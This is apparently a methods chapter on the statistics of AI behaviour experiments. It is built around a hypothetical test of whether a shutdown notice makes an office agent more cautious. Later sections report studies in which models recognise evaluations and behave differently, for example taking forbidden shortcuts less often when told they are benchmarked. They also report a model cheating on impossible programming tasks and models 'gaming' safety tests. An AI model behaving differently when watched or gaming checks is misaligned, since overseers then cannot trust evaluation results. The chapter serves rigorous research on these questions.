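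The result is now barely significant. Even if the true effect is exactly 10 points, a repeat with 20 new scenarios would have only slightly more than an even chance of reaching significance. The researchers would need about 34 scenarios for an 80% chance. For the same chance of detecting the 3-point effect that depended on whose shutdown the notice announced, they would need about 350, assuming that effect varied as much between scenarios as the 10-point one.

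Random variation between completions would alone produce a standard deviation of only about 8 points, not 20, so the real effects differ between scenarios with a standard deviation of about 18. (The squares of independent standard deviations add, and 8² + 18² is about 20².) If the real effects have a roughly bell-shaped distribution, the shutdown notice lowers the share of safe choices in nearly three scenarios out of ten. Anyone who concludes that fear makes the agent cautious would need to explain why the notice has the opposite effect in those scenarios.

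### Mixed models and cluster bootstraps

A simple way to analyse such data is to average the completions within each scenario and use only the averages. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) also recommends summarising each independent run with one number by default. Two other methods are useful when scenarios have different numbers of completions or the design has several factors.

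A mixed model estimates the average effect of the notice and how much the scenarios vary. It should include a random intercept, which allows the agent to be more cautious in some scenarios than in others whichever notice it reads, and a random slope, which allows the notice to have a larger effect in some scenarios.

Barr and colleagues explain the difference between random intercepts and random slopes with a pet-food company that serves two recipes to seven cats and measures 56 meals. A random intercept captures the tendency of some cats to eat more of everything, but only a random slope captures a cat's preference for one recipe. Without the slope, the preferences of these seven cats can look like those of cats in general. In their simulations, leaving it out could produce very high false-positive rates.

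A cluster bootstrap makes fewer assumptions about the shape of the variation. A program draws 20 scenarios at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, and keeps all the completions from each scenario it draws. It calculates the difference between the notices and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval. Drawing individual completions instead of whole scenarios would again treat completions from the same scenario as independent.

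*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) uses resampling to check its sample size. From the data for 60 "LLM-participants" per model, the researchers redrew groups of 5 to 60 to see how precise their estimates would be at each size. They note that the data came from an earlier wording of the prompts, and that they did not test whether answers to the corrected wording vary as much. Adding participants makes the estimate for each model more precise but does not increase the number of models in the study.

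Both methods need a reasonable number of clusters. *GYROval* puts the usual minimum for one standard correction at about 50, and reports that with 11 to 20 clusters, a test meant to have a 5% false-positive rate has a rate of 8% to 12%. With only 20 scenarios, the test on 20 paired differences is safer because its multiplier of 2.09 already allows for the small number of scenarios. Researchers no longer have to program these analyses themselves, because the software library that *evalci* (2026) describes uses decades-old methods to handle pairing, clusters and multiple tests.

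### Narrow ranges, ceilings and refusals

Language models often give less varied answers than people do, which can make a trivial effect look large. Psychologists commonly divide a difference by the standard deviation of the scores to get a standardised effect, and by convention they call 0.8 or more large. Suppose a notice raises a rating of tension by 0.1 on a 7-point scale. If people's ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the standardised effect is a negligible 0.1. If a model's ratings have a standard deviation of 0.1, the same shift gives a standardised effect of 1. Lin gives the example of a significant change in moral ratings that all lie within 0.3 points of each other on a 7-point scale. Researchers should report the difference in the original units and show the spread.

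A ceiling has the opposite effect. If the agent already takes the safe option 97% of the time after the printer notice, the shutdown notice can raise that by at most 3 points. A change from 97% to 98% multiplies the odds of a safe choice by about 1.5, as does a change from 40% to 50%. Researchers can measure the agent's baseline rate of safe choices in a pilot run, then adjust the prize until that rate is near 50%.

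Ceiling effects are a particular problem in factorial designs. If news of any agent's shutdown already brings safe choices close to 100%, news of the reader's own shutdown cannot raise them much further, and the part of the effect specific to the reader's own shutdown will seem to disappear.

Refusals are missing data, and researchers can bound their influence by counting them all as gambles and then all as safe choices. Suppose the agent never refuses after the printer notice and plays safe 40% of the time. After the shutdown notice, it refuses in 100 of 1,000 runs and plays safe in 450 of the other 900. The rate of safe choices after the shutdown notice would be 45% if every refusal counted as a gamble and 55% if every refusal counted as a safe choice. The effect is therefore between 5 and 15 percentage points, before allowing for sampling error. With 250 refusals and 375 safe choices in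 the other 750 runs, the range would be −2.5 to 22.5 points, and the data alone would not show whether the shutdown notice made safe choices more or less common.

In the runs where the steering stayed on during the report, and in their controls, 12,309 of 31,200 reports gave no usable category. Ferrara had a judge label them instead of discarding them, and excluded only 129 empty reports. This avoids a large gap in the data, but about two fifths of the results from these runs depend on the judge.

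### When another experiment costs almost nothing

A researcher who studies people may need a year for twenty experiments, but twenty experiments on a language model may take an afternoon. Suppose the researchers try five styles of notice with four different gambles, and that no notice has any effect. Each of the 20 experiments still has a 5% chance of a false positive. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is

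1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

A team that publishes only its best combination would thus have a "significant" result about two-thirds of the time. Readers would see a correctly calculated *p*-value and have no way to know about the other 19 combinations. Lin describes the same risk with sweeps of prompt formats and temperatures, where researchers may report the one successful setting as if it were the only one they tried.

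The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a result needs *p* < 0.0025, which keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%. The correction is strict, so some real effects fail to reach significance, especially if the tests overlap heavily.

Correcting for multiple tests makes one of Ferrara's results much less convincing. Ferrara tested 108 combinations of model, emotion, wording and strength. In one of them, the model was more likely to report some change, without naming the right emotion, when the emotion vector was present than when it saw only its altered text. It reported a change only with the vector present in 8 of 120 trials, and only with the altered text alone in none. Without correction, this result has a *p*-value of 2 × (1/2)⁸, or about 0.008. A Bonferroni correction for 108 tests would require less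 than 0.0005, so the result is worth repeating but is not yet convincing.

Choosing when to stop collecting data is another hidden form of multiple testing. If researchers check their data at five equally spaced points and stop at the first significant result, the false-positive rate rises from 5% to about 14%. Researchers can always generate more completions, so it is easy to keep going until the result looks right.

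### Showing that an effect is absent or small

A non-significant result does not show that there is no effect. The unpaired experiment with 20 scenarios per condition could not distinguish a 10-point rise from zero, but it could not rule out a 25-point rise either. To support a claim of no effect, researchers have to show which effects the data rule out.

For an event that never happened, the calculation is short. In most of Ferrara's combinations, not one of 120 trials had the model naming the right emotion only when the vector was present. If the true rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no such trial would be (1 − *p*)¹²⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

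*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/120) ≈ 0.025

The one-sided 95% upper bound is therefore about 2.5%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer. Ferrara's result makes a rate as high as 10% very hard to believe under those conditions, but it does not show that models can never make such reports.

The 2.5% bound also depends on the unit of analysis. Ferrara used 120 different tasks. If the 120 trials had been 12 completions of each of ten tasks, and completions of the same task always agreed, there would have been only ten independent observations and the bound would have been about 26%. Ferrara also states that the 2.5% bound applies to each combination separately. A Bonferroni correction for 95% confidence about all 108 combinations at once would raise the bound to about 6.2% for a combination with no such trials.

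Researchers can use an equivalence test to check whether the difference between two conditions is too small to matter. They first decide on the smallest difference that would matter in each direction, then check whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between those two limits. The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests at 5% each.

Suppose the researchers test whether the agent's caution persists after the operator withdraws the shutdown notice, and decide that a difference of less than 5 points is too small to matter. Across 20 paired scenarios, they find an average difference of 1 point, with a standard deviation of 20. The 90% interval runs from about −7 to 9 points, so they can't tell whether the caution persists. With 140 scenarios and the same average and spread, the interval would run from about −2 to 4 points, and they could conclude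 that any remaining effect is smaller than 5 points. They have to choose the 5-point limit before seeing the data, because a wide enough limit would make almost any result count as equivalent to zero.

### Preregistration and held-out prompts

Preregistration means publishing a dated plan before collecting the data. Lin recommends it for research on language models and notes that it is still rare. For the shutdown notice, researchers should state in the plan whether they expect fear to make choices safer or riskier, which readout is the main one, and what counts as an independent observation. They should also specify the number of scenarios and completions, the model version and temperature, the treatment of refusals, and the analysis. They can still explore the data afterwards if they label those results as exploratory.

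A preregistered plan is weaker protection here than in research on people, because a team could run the whole experiment privately in an hour, see which version works, and then preregister that version. This need not be dishonest, since researchers have to try out prompts to find out whether the agent understands the task, and they will naturally remember which ones gave interesting answers.

Held-out prompts help with this problem. The researchers might develop the notices, the gamble and the scoring program on 20 scenarios while someone who has not seen any results writes 100 more and withholds them until the plan is public. The team then runs the held-out scenarios once, with the settings already fixed, and reports the result whatever it is. The held-out scenarios should differ from the first set in more than wording, because an experiment tuned to one notice will probably also work with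 a paraphrase of it. If the effect is 10 points in the development scenarios but 2 points in the new ones, 2 points is the better estimate.

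## Whether a result holds for other models and settings

A result carries over to a new case only if whatever produced it is also present there. A shutdown notice that makes one model more cautious across many held-out office scenarios may not have the same effect in Hindi, on another developer's model, on the next version of the same model, in an office where the agent does real work, or on a person.

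### Other wordings and languages

An effect survives rewording if the model is responding to what the notice means. Lin reports that trivial changes, such as extra spaces or different punctuation, have moved models' accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Researchers who have tried only one format should therefore claim the effect only for that format. Paraphrasing the notice changes its wording but not its layout, so researchers should also vary the format, presenting the notice as an email, a chat message or a line in a log.

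Translating a prompt can change its associations. The usual term for "shut down" may sound more like death in one language than in another, and some languages may have fewer stories about doomed machines. If post-training used mostly English conversations, an assistant that stays calm in English might be less calm in other languages. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) tests three model families with matched requests in English and five Indic languages, a design that emotion research could copy.

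An experiment run in several languages needs both the shutdown notice and the printer notice in each language. Lin describes a study of cultural differences that used Chinese prompts for simulated Chinese participants and English prompts for simulated Americans, so nobody could tell whether culture or language caused the differences.

### Distress after repeated rejection

*Gemma Needs Help* shows how much a result can depend on the choice of model. The researchers gave nine models from seven families unsolvable number puzzles and ordinary questions, then rejected their answers over several turns. Many of the rejections were neutral, such as "No, that's not right. Try again." Claude Sonnet 4 scored about 4,000 replies per model for expressed frustration on a scale from 0 to 10.

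In the eight-turn conversations, Gemma 27B's average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the last. More than 70% of its eight-turn runs reached 5 or higher, which the researchers count as high. The figure was below 1% for every model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. Someone who tested only Gemma might have concluded that language models become distressed when people reject their work, and someone who tested only Claude or GPT might have concluded that they stay calm.

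A second judge, GPT-5-mini, rescored 260 replies and came within one point of the first judge on 78% of them, so the difference between families is unlikely to depend on the choice of judge. The cause of the rise in scores over turns is less certain. Each turn added both a rejection and another apologetic reply from Gemma to the context, and all eight conditions included rejections. Running eight turns of accepted answers would show how much of the rise comes from the length of the conversation, and replacing Gemma's earlier replies with calm ones would show how much comes from its own apologies.

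The pattern also appeared to some extent in a model not made by Google. In an earlier, less formal test with different puzzles and a different judge, Microsoft's small Phi-4 multimodal model scored 5 or higher in 20.3% of its fifth-turn replies, compared with 34.2% for Gemma. Much of what Phi-4 wrote at the higher scores was garbled, and the researchers did not investigate the result further.

### Where the difference between families came from

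If an effect is present in a base model, meaning one with no post-training, the model probably learned it from human text. Other base models trained on similar text are likely to show it too. If the effect appears only after post-training, it may be specific to one developer's assistant.

Base models don't reliably take part in a chat, so the researchers gave Gemma, Qwen and OLMo models the beginning of a reply and had them continue it. The beginnings came from 20 of Gemma's frustrated replies, which Claude had paraphrased to hide Gemma's style. Each beginning ended either after 20 tokens or where emotional language first appeared.

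The base models behaved similarly. On the ordinary questions, 14% of OLMo's continuations were highly frustrated, compared with 8% of Gemma's and 5% of Qwen's, so Gemma's base model was not the most frustrated of the three. Post-training increased frustration in Gemma's output and reduced it in the other two models' output. When the opening was still neutral, high frustration appeared in 6% of the post-trained Gemma's continuations, 2% of the base Gemma's, and none of the post-trained Qwen's or OLMo's.

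That last comparison uses only ten beginnings, all from Gemma's own conversations, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The opposite directions of change are more informative, and suggest that Gemma's distress comes largely from Google's post-training, although the researchers could not see that training and don't know which part was responsible.

An experiment on fear could use the same comparison. Some developers publish their models at several stages of training, so researchers can give the shutdown notice to the base model and to each later version. A base model needs a different format, such as an unfinished story about an office agent. The post-trained versions should complete the same story, so that an effect of the format isn't mistaken for an effect of training.

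### Fewer frustrated words, or less frustration?

The researchers also tried to make Gemma calmer. Adding reassurance to the prompts lowered its average score in three-turn conversations from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of replies still scored 5 or higher. Training it to imitate 650 calm replies did not help. Direct preference optimisation did. This method shows a model pairs of replies and makes the preferred one more likely. After one pass through 280 pairs of calm and frustrated replies to number puzzles, the share of high scores across all the tests fell from 35% to 0.3%. The model did no worse on tests of mathematics and reasoning.

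This training might have taught Gemma only to hide its frustration, so the researchers looked for signs of that inside the model. They sorted about 1,200 words by emotion and calculated how strongly the activity in the middle layers favoured each group. In highly frustrated conversations, the original Gemma favoured negative emotion words by up to about 1.5 standard deviations more than in ordinary conversations. The retrained model peaked at about 0.5 on the same conversations. Retraining only layers 30 to 35 worked nearly as well as retraining every layer, while retraining only the layers from 40 onwards did little.

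These results count against the idea that the training added a filter just before the output. They are weaker evidence that an emotion-like state diminished, because the internal measure is built from emotion words. A model that had learned to avoid such words could prepare fewer of them in its middle layers even if nothing else had changed. The researchers acknowledge that hidden emotions would be hard to detect without some standard other than the emotion in the text.

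A stronger test would measure something that contains no emotional language, such as cheating on impossible programming tasks, which Claude did more when steered with "desperate". If the retrained Gemma still cheated or gave up as often after repeated rejection as the original did, the training would have changed how it writes more than how it behaves.

The training made Gemma much less likely to write extremely frustrated replies, but it did not reliably stop the frustration once such a reply was underway. When the researchers started the retrained model partway through an extremely frustrated reply, 38% of its continuations still scored 5 or higher.

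### New versions and more families

Unannounced updates can confound a comparison, and even an announced one can make a finding out of date. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum user peralice (2026) tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable on a task that tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut the rate of shortcuts from 34% to 7% in Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% in its predecessor, Fable 5.1. This was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

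Some results do hold across model versions. Lin cites a study in which GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on a personality questionnaire stayed stable over about four months and two versions. Since researchers can't know in advance which results will last, they should keep a small set of scenarios unpublished and rerun it on each new version.

A claim about language models in general needs several developers' models. Suppose shutdown notices were equally likely to raise or lower safe choices in any given family. The chance that all of *k* families would move in the same direction is

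2 × (1/2)^*k*

If an effect were equally likely to go in either direction in each model family, independently of the others, the probability that all the families would agree is about 0.06 for five families and 0.03 for six. A result based on direction alone therefore needs at least six agreeing families to be significant at the 0.05 level. This minimum is optimistic because developers train on much of the same text and copy each other's methods, so their models are not fully independent.

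### When the model suspects a test

The office agent might also behave differently in an experiment because it recognises that it is being tested. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a November 2026 study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen. They compared six models in a test of whether models respect warnings and in similar situations in real use of OpenAI's programming tool. The models' written reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, depending on the model, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% in real use.

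All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, though the test cases only roughly matched the real ones. The models' guesses about the test's purpose may explain the gap. Models succeeded in 61.3% of runs where they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of runs where they took it for a test of resisting malicious instructions. Runs were not randomly assigned to these groups, so the guess may not have caused the whole difference. A shutdown notice can also prompt different guesses, and an agent that thinks the experimenter is measuring obedience may choose differently from one that suspects a test of self-preservation.

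Counting the replies in which a model says it suspects a test misses any suspicion it doesn't voice. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. In every model, a probe could separate test prompts from ordinary conversations fairly well at the best layer. But a judge found any sign of suspicion in at most 6.1% of a model's replies, and the probe's reading for a prompt barely predicted whether the model would voice suspicion.

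Asking a model directly whether it is seeing a test can overstate what it notices unprompted. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had twelve models judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. The models rated a test transcript as more test-like than a real one with a probability of 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. Within the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best. Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that a later question cannot reveal whether the model had recognised the test while it was answering.

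Recognition rates also change over time. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no recognition to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

It is less clear how much recognition changes behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing stated suspicion had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models. Anthropic also describes only modest effects in Claude Opus 4.8, but the difference peralice found in Fable 5.2 was large. Researchers therefore have to measure the effect in the model they use.

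### Suspicion that differs between conditions

The agent may suspect a test more often after a notice that it will be replaced than after one about a broken office printer, because an AI learning of its own replacement is a familiar test scenario. That difference in suspicion can create an effect by itself. If the agent suspected a test equally often after both notices, suspicion could change the size of the effect but not create one.

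Suppose the agent suspects a test in 60% of runs after the shutdown notice and in 10% after the printer notice. Whichever notice it has read, it plays safe 58% of the time when suspicious and 38% of the time otherwise. The rates of safe choices would be

shutdown: 0.6 × 58% + 0.4 × 38% = 50%

printer: 0.1 × 58% + 0.9 × 38% = 40%

This reproduces the whole ten-point effect without any response to the threat.

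The researchers can have separate copies of the model rate how test-like each notice seems, then revise the notices until the ratings match. This is better than discarding the runs in which the agent mentions a test. Discarding them would keep the runs in which the agent suspects a test without mentioning it, and would leave a more unusual selection of runs after the shutdown notice than after the printer notice. The researchers can also tell half of the agents in each condition that they are in a test. If the two notices no longer produce different results among those agents, unequal suspicion becomes a likely explanation for the original difference.

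### What realistic tasks can repair

Realistic tasks remove obvious signs of a test, such as invented company names or obstacles that serve only to provoke a reaction. Giving an agent real files and working tools also makes the task look less like a test. Recorded conversations add the spelling mistakes, changes of subject and dull requests that invented prompts often lack.

But the shutdown notice still has to come from the experimenters. If they instead use recorded conversations in which users threatened an assistant with shutdown, they lose random assignment. Those users may have been angrier or had harder tasks, and either could explain the assistant's behaviour. Inserting the notice into randomly chosen recordings restores random assignment but may make the conversation look artificial. Infobae reports that, according to OpenAI, models can notice inconsistencies in simulated tool results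 even when the rest comes from real conversations.

Recordings also carry traces of the model that produced them. Even after Li and colleagues had models rewrite up to nine of the last messages in a conversation, which model wrote the original accounted for 8.4% to 11.3% of the variation in how test-like the conversations seemed. For the office agent, the researchers should therefore use recordings from the same model family and put each one in both conditions. Public recordings are also an imperfect sample of any company's real traffic.

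Models may still recognise that they are being tested. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's view that its models may do so more consistently than researchers believe. A calm response to the shutdown notice in a test is therefore limited evidence of how a model would respond in real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly notes that the absence of observed failures in its safety tests does not establish reliability across settings.

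### People and agents facing the same predators

Similar answers from models and people are not enough to carry a result over to people, as the dispute about clinical pilots on language models has shown. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents repeat a foraging task that 764 people had done. On each trial, the forager chose one of nine locations. Location *x* gave *x*² points, but a predator was more likely to attack at locations worth more, and a forager who was attacked lost 10 points. There were two predators, one more dangerous than the other, and foragers had to learn the risk from experience.

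| | Llama-3.3-70B agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Average location, less dangerous predator | 5.01 | 5.66 |
| Average location, more dangerous predator | 3.49 | 4.23 |
| Average risk preference | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Standard deviation of risk preference | 0.19 | 0.33 |

Both groups stayed safer when the threat was greater, the agents by 1.52 locations and the people by 1.43. A calm forager who only wanted points would also retreat from the more dangerous predator, so this similarity doesn't show that the groups shared a fear response, or even that the people were afraid, which Okada and colleagues don't claim.

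To estimate risk preference, they assumed that each forager valued a location at

*p* × (*x*²)^θ − (1 − *p*) × 10^θ

where *p* is the learned chance of avoiding an attack and θ is the risk preference. With θ = 1, the 81 points at location 9 count 8.1 times as much as the loss of 10. With θ = 0.5, they count only about 2.8 times as much, so the forager is more cautious.

The agents' risk preferences varied only a little more than half as much as people's. The 100 agents were also copies of one model, so they differed only in their random draws and in what happened to them during the task. Such agents would show little of the variation needed to study why some people are more fearful than others.

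Okada and colleagues then made the agents more varied by giving them written personas with different attitudes to risk. The average locations of these agents had a standard deviation of 1.89, compared with 1.36 for people. The researchers needed this variety to study pairs, but it came from their own instructions, so even a spread that matched people's would not show that the agents differed for the same reasons people do.

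In pairs, the outcome depended on the average of the two choices. Both people and agents moved towards their partners, but in different ways. People adjusted strongly to how far apart the partners were and responded to their partner's last move. Agents adjusted only about a fifth as much to the distance and showed no detectable response to the last move. The bolder partner gave way more among people, while the more cautious partner did so among agents.

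An average doesn't show how choices vary between individuals. A group in which half choose location 2 and half choose location 6 has the same average as a group in which everyone chooses 4. To argue that people and the model share a process, researchers need to compare this variation, how choices change after an attack, and which changes to the task make the effect disappear. Even then, this study covers one model, and another might resemble people more or less.

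### Which claims need a model and a date

Claims about the logic of the shutdown-notice experiment survive a change of model, but most claims about what it found do not.

| Claim | What happens with another model |
|---|---|
| A move from 40% to 50% safe choices could come from confusion as well as fear | It still holds, because it follows from the design |
| People would probably choose more cautiously after such a notice | It does not depend on the office agent, but the researchers should name the forecasting models and check the forecast with people |
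| The shutdown notice raises safe choices by ten points | It needs a new experiment, and the original claim needs the model version, date, language and settings |
| The agent says it is not afraid | It may reverse, because developers train assistants to talk about feelings in different ways |
| Removing the fear vector shrinks the effect | The researchers have to build a new vector, because the old one belongs to one set of weights |
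| Shutdown notices make language models more cautious | It needs results from several developers, with every model and date named |

The order of the conditions may carry over to other models better than the size of the effect. Post-training can make one assistant cautious about everything and another bold, which would raise or lower all of a model's percentages together. If models from six developers all labelled the most messages as threatening after a notice of their own shutdown, fewer after a notice of a colleague's, and fewer still after equally sad news, that shared order would be better evidence of a common response to threat than a ten-point rise in each model. A researcher could still claim it only for the models tested, since *Gemma Needs Help* found that another model family can behave quite differently.
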